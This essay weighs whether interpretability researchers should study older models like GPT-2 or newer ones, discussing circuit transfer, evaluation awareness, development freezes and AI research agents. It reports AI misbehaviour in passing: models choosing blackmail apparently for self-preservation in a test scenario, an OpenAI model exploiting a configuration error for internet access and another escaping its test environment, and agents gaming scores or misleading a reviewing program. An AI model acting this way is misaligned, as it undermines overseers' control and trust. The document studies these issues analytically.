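### A GPT-2 finding in Llama 3.1

In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) tested whether a mechanism found in two older models also exists in a newer one. Ortu and others had studied the mechanism in 2024 by giving GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can finish this prompt with "Apple", which it learned in training, or copy "Google" from the prompt. Ortu's team found that a few attention heads largely determine which answer the model gives.

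Dotsinski and colleagues confirmed this in both models. The heads that favoured "Apple" did so mostly by suppressing "Google". When the researchers multiplied by five the weight that two of these heads in GPT-2 small gave to the false answer, the share of true answers rose from 5% to 46%. One of the two was head 10.7, which is consistent with the earlier finding that this head suppresses copying.

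They then tried Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024. The two answers still competed, but the heads were much less specialised. Disabling the main head that favoured the false answer, or strengthening the two that most favoured the true one, raised the share of true answers from 15% to only 22%.

The method may be at fault. The researchers looked for the important heads with the logit lens, which translates a model's activity partway through its layers into a prediction of the next word. Other research suggests that the logit lens is unreliable in larger models. In Llama, it showed almost no effect in the first 15 layers and then a sudden jump in the last layer, which the researchers couldn't explain. They don't know whether Llama spreads the work over more heads or has specialised heads that they failed to find.

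Within GPT-2 small, the original finding also depended on the prompt's wording and subject. When Dotsinski and colleagues rephrased the second sentence as a question, the share of true answers rose to about 50% without any change to the model. Strengthening the two heads made true answers the majority only for prompts about cars, computers and the internet. In the car and computer prompts, the product's name often contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator".

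*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports similar failures within single models. In GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, a circuit found on Mary-and-John sentences that used names didn't work on a version that used letters as labels, or vice versa. A finding that fails in a newer model may therefore have been too narrow from the start, and if so, studying only new models wouldn't solve the problem.

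### Differences in design

Each attention head in GPT-2 has its own learned numbers that determine which words it takes information from and what information it takes. In many newer models, groups of heads share some of these numbers, which saves memory.

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Pythia models, which have the older design, with three Qwen2.5 models, which have the newer one. Venkatesh counted how many attention heads had to be disabled to do 80% damage to a task. For Mary-and-John sentences, the count was two to five in Pythia and one in Qwen2.5. For repeating a sequence, it was 22 in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and six in a Qwen2.5 model of similar size. Venkatesh concludes that the newer design concentrates circuits in fewer heads, so large modern models may be easier to study than people think.

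That conclusion is shaky. As Venkatesh acknowledges, the two families also differ in their training data and methods. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for both names and facts was in the first layer, so disabling it may have disrupted text processing in general. The control for the name task disabled a head in a middle layer, so it doesn't rule this out.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) suggests the opposite. Intervening on a single head changed up to 43–63% of answers in models with the older design, but only 20% in models with the newer one. Both studies suggest that the design affects what researchers find, but their results conflict on how.

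*Convergence Without Understanding* also compared the internal activity of different models. On a scale where 1 means the same structure, similarity was 0.875 before the point where a model settles on an answer and 0.274 after it. The paper predicts that findings about how models process their input will transfer, while findings about reasoning in the later layers probably won't. This is plausible, but the degree of similarity in activity doesn't prove whether two models use the same mechanism.

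### What GPT-2 small can't do

Researchers can't use an old model to study an ability it lacks. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, uses four models that vary in size, ability and how much researchers have studied them. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Mary-and-John sentences | Simple multiple choice | Addition | Easy science questions |
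| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% | 37% | 73% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 83% | 100% | 65% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 71% | 92% | 96% | 93% |

The multiple-choice questions were as easy as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" GPT-2 small got 6% right, while picking one of the four letters at random would have scored 25%. Mueller and colleagues say that a model should generally be able to do a task well before researchers try to explain how it does it. They also warn that GPT-2 small may use "qualitatively different mechanisms" from larger models trained on more data. They didn't test this possibility, but it would apply even to tasks that GPT-2 small does well.

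GPT-2 small also can't recognise that someone is testing it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) mentions two early reports of this ability, in Claude 3 Opus and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The ability probably develops gradually. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of the six models examined. At the best layer, it ranked a random test prompt above a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time.

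Smaller models may recognise tests differently from larger ones, though. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that models with fewer than 14 billion parameters rely mostly on a prompt's format, while the larger models in that study begin to use its context. Reformatting the prompts might therefore stop a small model from recognising a test but fail with a larger model that notices an implausible story.

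Researchers can make some older open models show a behaviour they otherwise wouldn't, for instance by training them further on invented documents. This lets them study test recognition in a model they can inspect, knowing what they trained into it. But doing so also changes the weights, and the artificial behaviour may work differently from one that arose on its own. The DeepMind team holds projects on such purpose-built models to a higher standard, as it does projects on GPT-2 small.

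### Why long reasoning defeats single-pass methods

Unlike reasoning models, GPT-2 small also can't usefully reason at length before it answers. Most interpretability techniques cover only the prediction of a single word. To make that prediction, the model runs the text through its layers once and gives every possible next word a probability. The same text always produces the same probabilities, apart from rounding, so if researchers replace the output of one head and run the pass again, they know that any change came from that head.

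A reasoning model may go through thousands of these passes. After each one, the software picks a word at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe the written text as the only lasting carrier of information between passes. The probability of an answer is therefore a sum over everything the model might write on the way:

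P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer given that reasoning)

Nobody can calculate this sum exactly. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of just ten words.

Randomness also makes it hard to tell what an intervention did. Suppose disabling a head has only a 0.1% chance of changing each word. The chance that a 5,000-word text stays the same is then 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Researchers would almost always get a different text after disabling the head, but two runs of the undamaged model would also differ.

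Some fast methods also fail because the output doesn't change smoothly. They use calculus to estimate how the output responds to a tiny change inside the model, but such a change usually leaves the chosen word the same and occasionally replaces it with another.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) proposed studying whole sentences instead of single words. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) developed this into a method called resampling. They keep the reasoning up to a certain sentence, have the model write the rest 100 times, and compare the outcomes with and without that sentence. Because models often repeat a deleted idea later, the researchers also count how many times they have to remove it before it stops reappearing.

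Macar and colleagues tested their method on four models in a fictional scenario in which an AI model blackmails someone, apparently to save itself. Removing sentences about self-preservation took one to four attempts and barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan had more effect. They take this as evidence that self-preservation doesn't drive the blackmail. But the method tests only what a model writes down. In another of their experiments, a hint that the model never mentioned still influenced its reasoning, so an unwritten motive might do the same.

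Researchers couldn't have found this problem, or a way to deal with it, by studying GPT-2 small. In slides about the study, Macar and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers may soon lose the chance to interpret models through their written reasoning, which is a good reason to study today's reasoning models now.

But older models can still help explain newer ones. In a project that the DeepMind team supervised, researchers compared a reasoning model with its base model, the version before reasoning training. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model goes back to check its work. The researchers then let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which suggests the base model already had many of the necessary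 skills.

### The newest model will soon be old

The case for moving to newer models is strongest when findings transfer to the next generation but gradually stop holding after that. If findings rarely transfer, what researchers learn about this year's model will also be of little use for next year's, and if they usually transfer, an older model may do just as well.

Even then, an old finding can be a better guide to the future than a new one. Suppose half of all findings hold in every later model, while each of the others has a 60% chance of surviving each new generation. The chance that a finding will hold in the next generation is then

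- 80% for a new finding about the newest model
- 52% for a finding about a model five generations older that nobody has checked since
- 97% for a finding about that older model that has held in every generation up to the newest.

The numbers are invented, but in general, findings that have held for several generations of models are more likely to keep holding. Researchers therefore need to test old findings on newer models as well as make new ones. They also need to keep the old models, so that when a finding fails on a new model, they can check whether it was true of the old one.

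*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that models' ability to recognize tests grows with model size according to a single mathematical rule across four model families, which would let developers forecast it. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, examined 11 models, with more sizes from each family, and found no such universal rule. In two families, the layer where test recognition was easiest to detect moved from late in the smaller models to early in the larger ones. Some of these models dated from 2024, and Manek couldn't have seen this shift by studying only the largest and newest.

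Knowing why a mechanism exists can also help researchers predict where else they will find it. Trott expected heads that look at the previous word to be common because they help predict the next one, which all these models learn to do. A mechanism that depends on a quirk of GPT-2's training data is much less likely to appear in other models. Gao's case for full understanding rests partly on a similar argument.

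In a 2020 passage that Trott quotes, Chris Olah and others wrote that researchers can build a catalogue of mechanisms that applies to all models if the models share most of them. If they share few, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of important models and "hope they stop changing every year". The evidence so far suggests something in between.

### Which findings justify going back

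Testing new methods is the clearest reason to return to an old model. The DeepMind team says that work on models far from future systems helps mostly by showing which methods are effective. In one of its projects, researchers found internal features that indicate whether a model knows anything about a person or thing. The team thinks this finding mattered more as evidence that sparse autoencoders can discover something unexpected than for what it revealed about false answers. Researchers still need to confirm that a method works on a current model before relying on it there, as the trouble with the logit lens in Llama shows.

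Returning to older models makes sense for studying mechanisms that researchers have reason to expect in most language models, provided someone checks for them in newer ones. Induction heads are a good example because researchers have found them in models of many sizes. Researchers also have reason to go back when they want to compare generations, especially when a new model does something its predecessor didn't.

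Mapping the exact position of every head in GPT-2 small is much harder to justify, unless the map helps with one of these aims. To study test recognition and long reasoning, researchers need models with those abilities, but not necessarily the newest ones. The reasoning models of 2025 are already old by the field's standards, and most questions about how they reason are still open.

The DeepMind team concludes only that one more researcher would probably do more good by working on safety problems in modern models, which is a narrower claim than the fourth step of the argument. That judgement depends partly on how many people already do each kind of work. If nearly everyone moved to the newest models, the next researcher might do more good by checking which old findings still hold.

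## What a development freeze would change

The case for putting one more researcher on modern models rests on the assumption that newer models will keep arriving. During a development freeze, the newest models at the start would still be the newest a year later. How much this would change what researchers study depends on which activities the freeze stops and whom it applies to.

### What stops and what stays newest

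If every developer stops training more capable models, the most capable model is the last one to finish training. Outsiders may not have seen it yet, though. A company with two finished models in reserve could release one three months into the freeze and the other at six months. The effect of a freeze also depends on which stage of training stops. If developers halt only pretraining, the long first stage, they can keep refining the models they have, which can turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model.

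A halt to releases differs from a development freeze in the strict sense because companies continue training models privately. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. If every company held back its models for a year, outsiders would keep studying the same models while laboratory staff moved on to newer ones.

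If only some developers stop, the newest model soon comes from one of the others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). By those estimates, a company that stopped alone would fall behind within months, and if all the US companies stopped, a Chinese model would probably take the lead within about a year. Researchers outside the companies who study models' internals might notice even less change, because they depend on open weights, which Alibaba and other Chinese developers could keep releasing.

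| What stops | Newest model for laboratory staff | Newest model for outsiders | What can still be new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training of more capable models, everywhere | The last one to finish training | The same one, once its owner releases it | Methods, fine-tuned variants, small models |
| Releases, everywhere | Keeps changing | The last one released | Methods, variants of open models, and unreleased models for staff |
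| Training at some companies | Stays the same at those companies | Changes when another developer releases one | Methods, variants, and models from developers outside the freeze |

### Why novelty would still pay

A worldwide halt to training would remove some of the pressure on authors to switch to newer models. Once the last finished models were out, no reviewer could ask for a more capable one released since the deadline, and a team could spend two years on a model without it looking dated. Building tools would also be more worthwhile. A team that spends six months building tools for a model and leaves it after eighteen months gets one year of use from them. If the team stays for three years, it gets two and a half years of use from the same work.

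The foraging rule supports the same conclusion. New models keep raising the average yield researchers could get elsewhere. Under a freeze, that average would slowly fall as researchers worked through the existing models, so they would have reason to stay longer with each one and leave less undiscovered.

Researchers would still be rewarded for novelty during a freeze, because reviewers can also give credit for a new method or for a model that nobody has examined before. Fine-tuning could supply as many unexamined models as researchers wanted. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that proposed 1,601 ways of retraining small open models, each designed to take about 30 minutes on a single chip. A researcher could make an unstudied model in about the same time.

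A freeze would also do little to draw researchers who want their work to be relevant to GPT-2 small. People would keep using the last models released before the freeze, so most safety research would focus on those. Those models would probably benefit the most, because researchers could study them for years while they were still the best in existence. Models that researchers had already left would benefit mainly if too many people were studying the newest ones, or if somebody funded work on the older ones.

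### A fifth year for Model A and Model B

The two imaginary models from the earlier comparison give a rough idea of how much researchers could find by returning to older models. After four years, researchers can still make about 41 findings on Model A, which is nearly exhausted, and 941 on Model B, which most of its researchers have abandoned. The number of findings in a year is again q × E × R, with q at 0.01 for Model A and 0.001 for Model B.

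| Fifth year | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 researcher-years | 20 × 0.01 × 41 ≈ 8.2 | 20 × 0.001 × 941 ≈ 18.8 |
| 10 researcher-years | 4.1 | 9.4 |
| 20 researcher-years, counting only the 30% of findings that transfer | 2.5 | 5.6 |

If the earlier trend had continued without a freeze, both models would have produced about 8.2 findings. Model B would have had fewer than nine researcher-years of work left by then. Bringing it back to 20 researcher-years therefore adds more than ten findings, while Model A gains nothing because its 20 researchers never left. At 10 researcher-years, Model B gains only about one finding, so a freeze that drew a few people back to an abandoned model would hardly change the number of papers.

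The difference grows with time. Over five years at 20 researcher-years a year, studying Model A would produce about 28 findings and studying Model B about 90.

The 30% in the last row is invented, but a discount like it is needed if the aim is to make later models safe, and it can change where people should work. Suppose the same 20 researchers could make only 10 findings in a year on the newest model, but 80% of those findings would hold in its successor. That would leave 8 useful findings, compared with 5.6 from Model B, even though Model B had the higher yield. A freeze wouldn't remove this advantage of the newest model.

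#### When researchers need a new method

Now suppose that Model A has another 900 findings that present methods can't reach. Its fifth year still produces 8.2 findings from 20 researcher-years. If a new method brought 200 of the 900 within reach at the start of the year, the same people would make

20 × 0.01 × 241 ≈ 48 findings

Somebody has to develop that method, and the time comes out of other work. Say the freeze lasts two years and half of the researchers spend the first year on a new method. The other half make 4.1 findings that year. If the method works, all 20 researchers then make about 47 in the second year, for a total of 51. If it fails, they make 7.4, for a total of 11.5. Had everybody ignored new methods, the two years would have produced 14.7 findings. The gamble pays off on average when

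11.5 + 40p > 14.7

where p is the chance of success, so anything above about 8% is enough. In a freeze of one year, the same researchers would have given up half their findings and had no time to use the method. Anyone planning such work needs to know in advance roughly how long the freeze will last.

### The dispute over extra time

People have disagreed about whether safety researchers would use a freeze well since at least 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose predicted that alignment research would enter another "winter", in which progress would stall and false but plausible ideas would become orthodoxy because nobody had the evidence to refute them. She thought earlier alignment research had already spread several such ideas, including the expectation that AI systems would rigidly maximise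 some fixed goal. She accepted that researchers would do some good work during a pause.

Much of the argument was about politics. In the discussion of *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose rejected the suggestion that a temporary pause could lead to stronger international regulation. She thought a global pause was highly unlikely, if that was what the suggestion meant, and she opposed one anyway. A critic who replied to the guest-post version of her essay wrote that the crux was whether other countries would join. Rob Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, wanted a multilateral agreement to pause large training runs. These replies concern whether a freeze could happen and mostly don't address Belrose's prediction about research.

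Later work on GPT-2 small partly answers Belrose's argument. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers refuted or corrected several claims about the Mary-and-John circuit without a new model. Under a freeze, they could still do the same for claims about any existing model. Her argument is stronger for claims about abilities that no model has yet. If developers had stopped training when she wrote her essay, researchers couldn't have found out how a model behaves when it recognises a test, and might still be arguing about it in the abstract. The earliest reports of that ability concern Claude 3 Opus, from 2024.

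Critics in 2023 also feared that companies would store up improvements during a pause and use them all at once when it ended. This would make old findings less useful. In the earlier example, 80% of new findings about the newest model hold in the next generation. If the first model after a freeze is two generations ahead, only 68% hold in it. More findings would hold after a smaller step, though a freeze would also give researchers longer to make them.

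Much of the argument in 2026 is about how much time is needed. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that society may need the option to buy time, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he wants companies to slow down. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports that he has also argued that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

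The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Its members doubt that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping them. They want companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*).

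The length of the freeze also affects which research on existing models makes sense. In a one-year freeze, the practical approach of Google DeepMind's interpretability team looks better than Leo Gao's pursuit of full understanding. A ten-year freeze would make Gao's approach much easier to defend, and would give ARC time to find out whether its methods can work on models with more than a few hundred parameters.

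A freeze could also preserve the chance to interpret models through their written reasoning, which Macar and colleagues fear may soon disappear. If developers stopped replacing the models that still reason in readable text, researchers would have longer to study them while people were still using them.

### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI halted training of its most capable models in late September 2026 and resumed it on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One of its research models had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws the agents found. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool.

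Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the halt was OpenAI's second in three months and that the company expected to need more. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company was moving resources towards safety after another unreleased model escaped its test environment. Some attention therefore shifted to safety, but the work Reuters describes was urgent security work on current systems. A company that has just found a security flaw is unlikely to use the pause to study older models such as GPT-2.

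Anthropic's delay was longer and was not prompted by an incident. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. One reader pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That could matter more for research than the delay if they stay there after January. Another reader wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would use the time to refine them anyway.

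The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks its forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is so low because Anthropic's other research continues. When pretraining starts, Anthropic can use any better training methods it discovered during the six weeks, so it recovers most of the lost time.

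Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has promised to try 14 days. Gould and Bostock calculated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Even a 126-day delay is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. New models would also keep appearing, so the rule would give safety researchers little reason to stay with the old ones.

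Neither halt can show whether researchers would return to older models in a real freeze. The models of 2023 took about a year and a half to reach their peak use, and authors who submitted to ICLR in September 2025 waited almost seven weeks for their reviews. Few people would drop a project for a pause that might end before they had set up a new one. Other companies also kept training models, so there was no reason to expect new releases to stop.

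Even if everyone had returned on the first day, the results would have been too few to interpret. Six weeks of work by 20 people is about 2.3 researcher-years. At fifth-year yields, that would produce about one finding on Model A and two on Model B. If findings arrive at random, Model B would produce one finding or none more than a third of the time, so an observer could easily mistake it for Model A.

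### AI agents as a source of attention

Researchers leave old models partly because their time is limited. AI agents could change that, and whoever pays for them can assign them to an unfashionable model without harming anyone's career. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

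Chen and colleagues provide some of the best evidence of what agents can already do for safety. They used teams of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and complying with disguised harmful requests. Two of the target models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, dated from 2024 and were about two years old at the time.

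Each agent read earlier research, wrote up a training method, retrained the model and received a score. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(result after training − result before) / (perfect result − result before)

The researchers combined scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. For example, scores of 0.4 and 0.1 on two benchmarks give a geometric mean of √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2, and a zero on either makes the total zero. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

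The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the gains held on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Experienced safety researchers had contributed ideas for seven of the failures, and on those the agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

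The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for their experiments, while the researchers received $150 an hour. At those rates, 20 researcher-years of 2,000 hours each would cost $160,000 with agents and $6 million with researchers. An hour of an agent's work may be worth less than an hour of a specialist's, but even if it were worth much less, the agent could still be better value.

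Cheap attention would quickly separate the two imaginary models. With ten times as much work, R shrinks noticeably within the year, so the number of findings becomes

R × (1 − e^(−qE))

For 200 researcher-years in the fifth year, this gives about 35 findings on Model A, most of what was left, and 171 on Model B. After that, adding more agents would produce almost no new findings on Model A without a new method.

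The calculation holds only if agents find what a larger group of people would find, which is doubtful. In the bug bounty data, newcomers seemed to help because they looked at software differently. Agents running on the same model may all look in the same place. Chen and colleagues found that 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used one basic approach, as did 95% of those for power seeking. Scores still rose, but a benchmark rewards refining one good idea, whereas research on an unexplained mechanism may need several very different ones.

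Somebody also has to check the results. If verifying each finding took one person two weeks, the 171 findings on Model B would take that person more than six years. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of their 1,601 cases. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and some had tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. Other software could at least check the agents' scores in that study, but an explanation of a circuit usually has no such score.

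People still choose the targets, and in this study they picked the ten failures and the benchmarks. An agent can't measure its progress on a failure that is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test. Some failures may also appear only after days of work, which would make each attempt much slower than a 30-minute training run. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), frmsaul argues that automating measurable tasks would free people to decide which measurements are worth improving. That would ease the shortage of attention for measurable tasks, but not for choosing what to measure, which determines the rest of the work.

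Agents aren't yet good at deciding which safety research to pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. The test measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong, and it uses only pairs on which they felt confident. Experts might disagree on harder choices, such as whether to spend a year on GPT-2 small or on a current reasoning model.

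Models do better once somebody has set the question. *TasteVal* (2026) found that the best model designed experiments for a given problem better than its expert baseline. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report much the same pattern in political economy, where the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published but mostly failed to pick better questions. A freeze would hold these abilities roughly where they are, though people could still improve them with better software and instructions. This is a real drawback if understanding old models depends mainly on a method that only a more capable AI would invent.

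*IdeaTaste* (2026) points to a different weakness in models. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on research up to 2025, with what the same fields published in 2026. The proposals shared the fields' tasks and general methods but rarely included the concrete approaches that researchers went on to use. This scoring can count a good original idea as a miss, although experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the most unusual ones lowest. If agents mostly pursue whatever a field is already working on, they may also follow it in studying the newest models, unless the people running them assign them to older ones.
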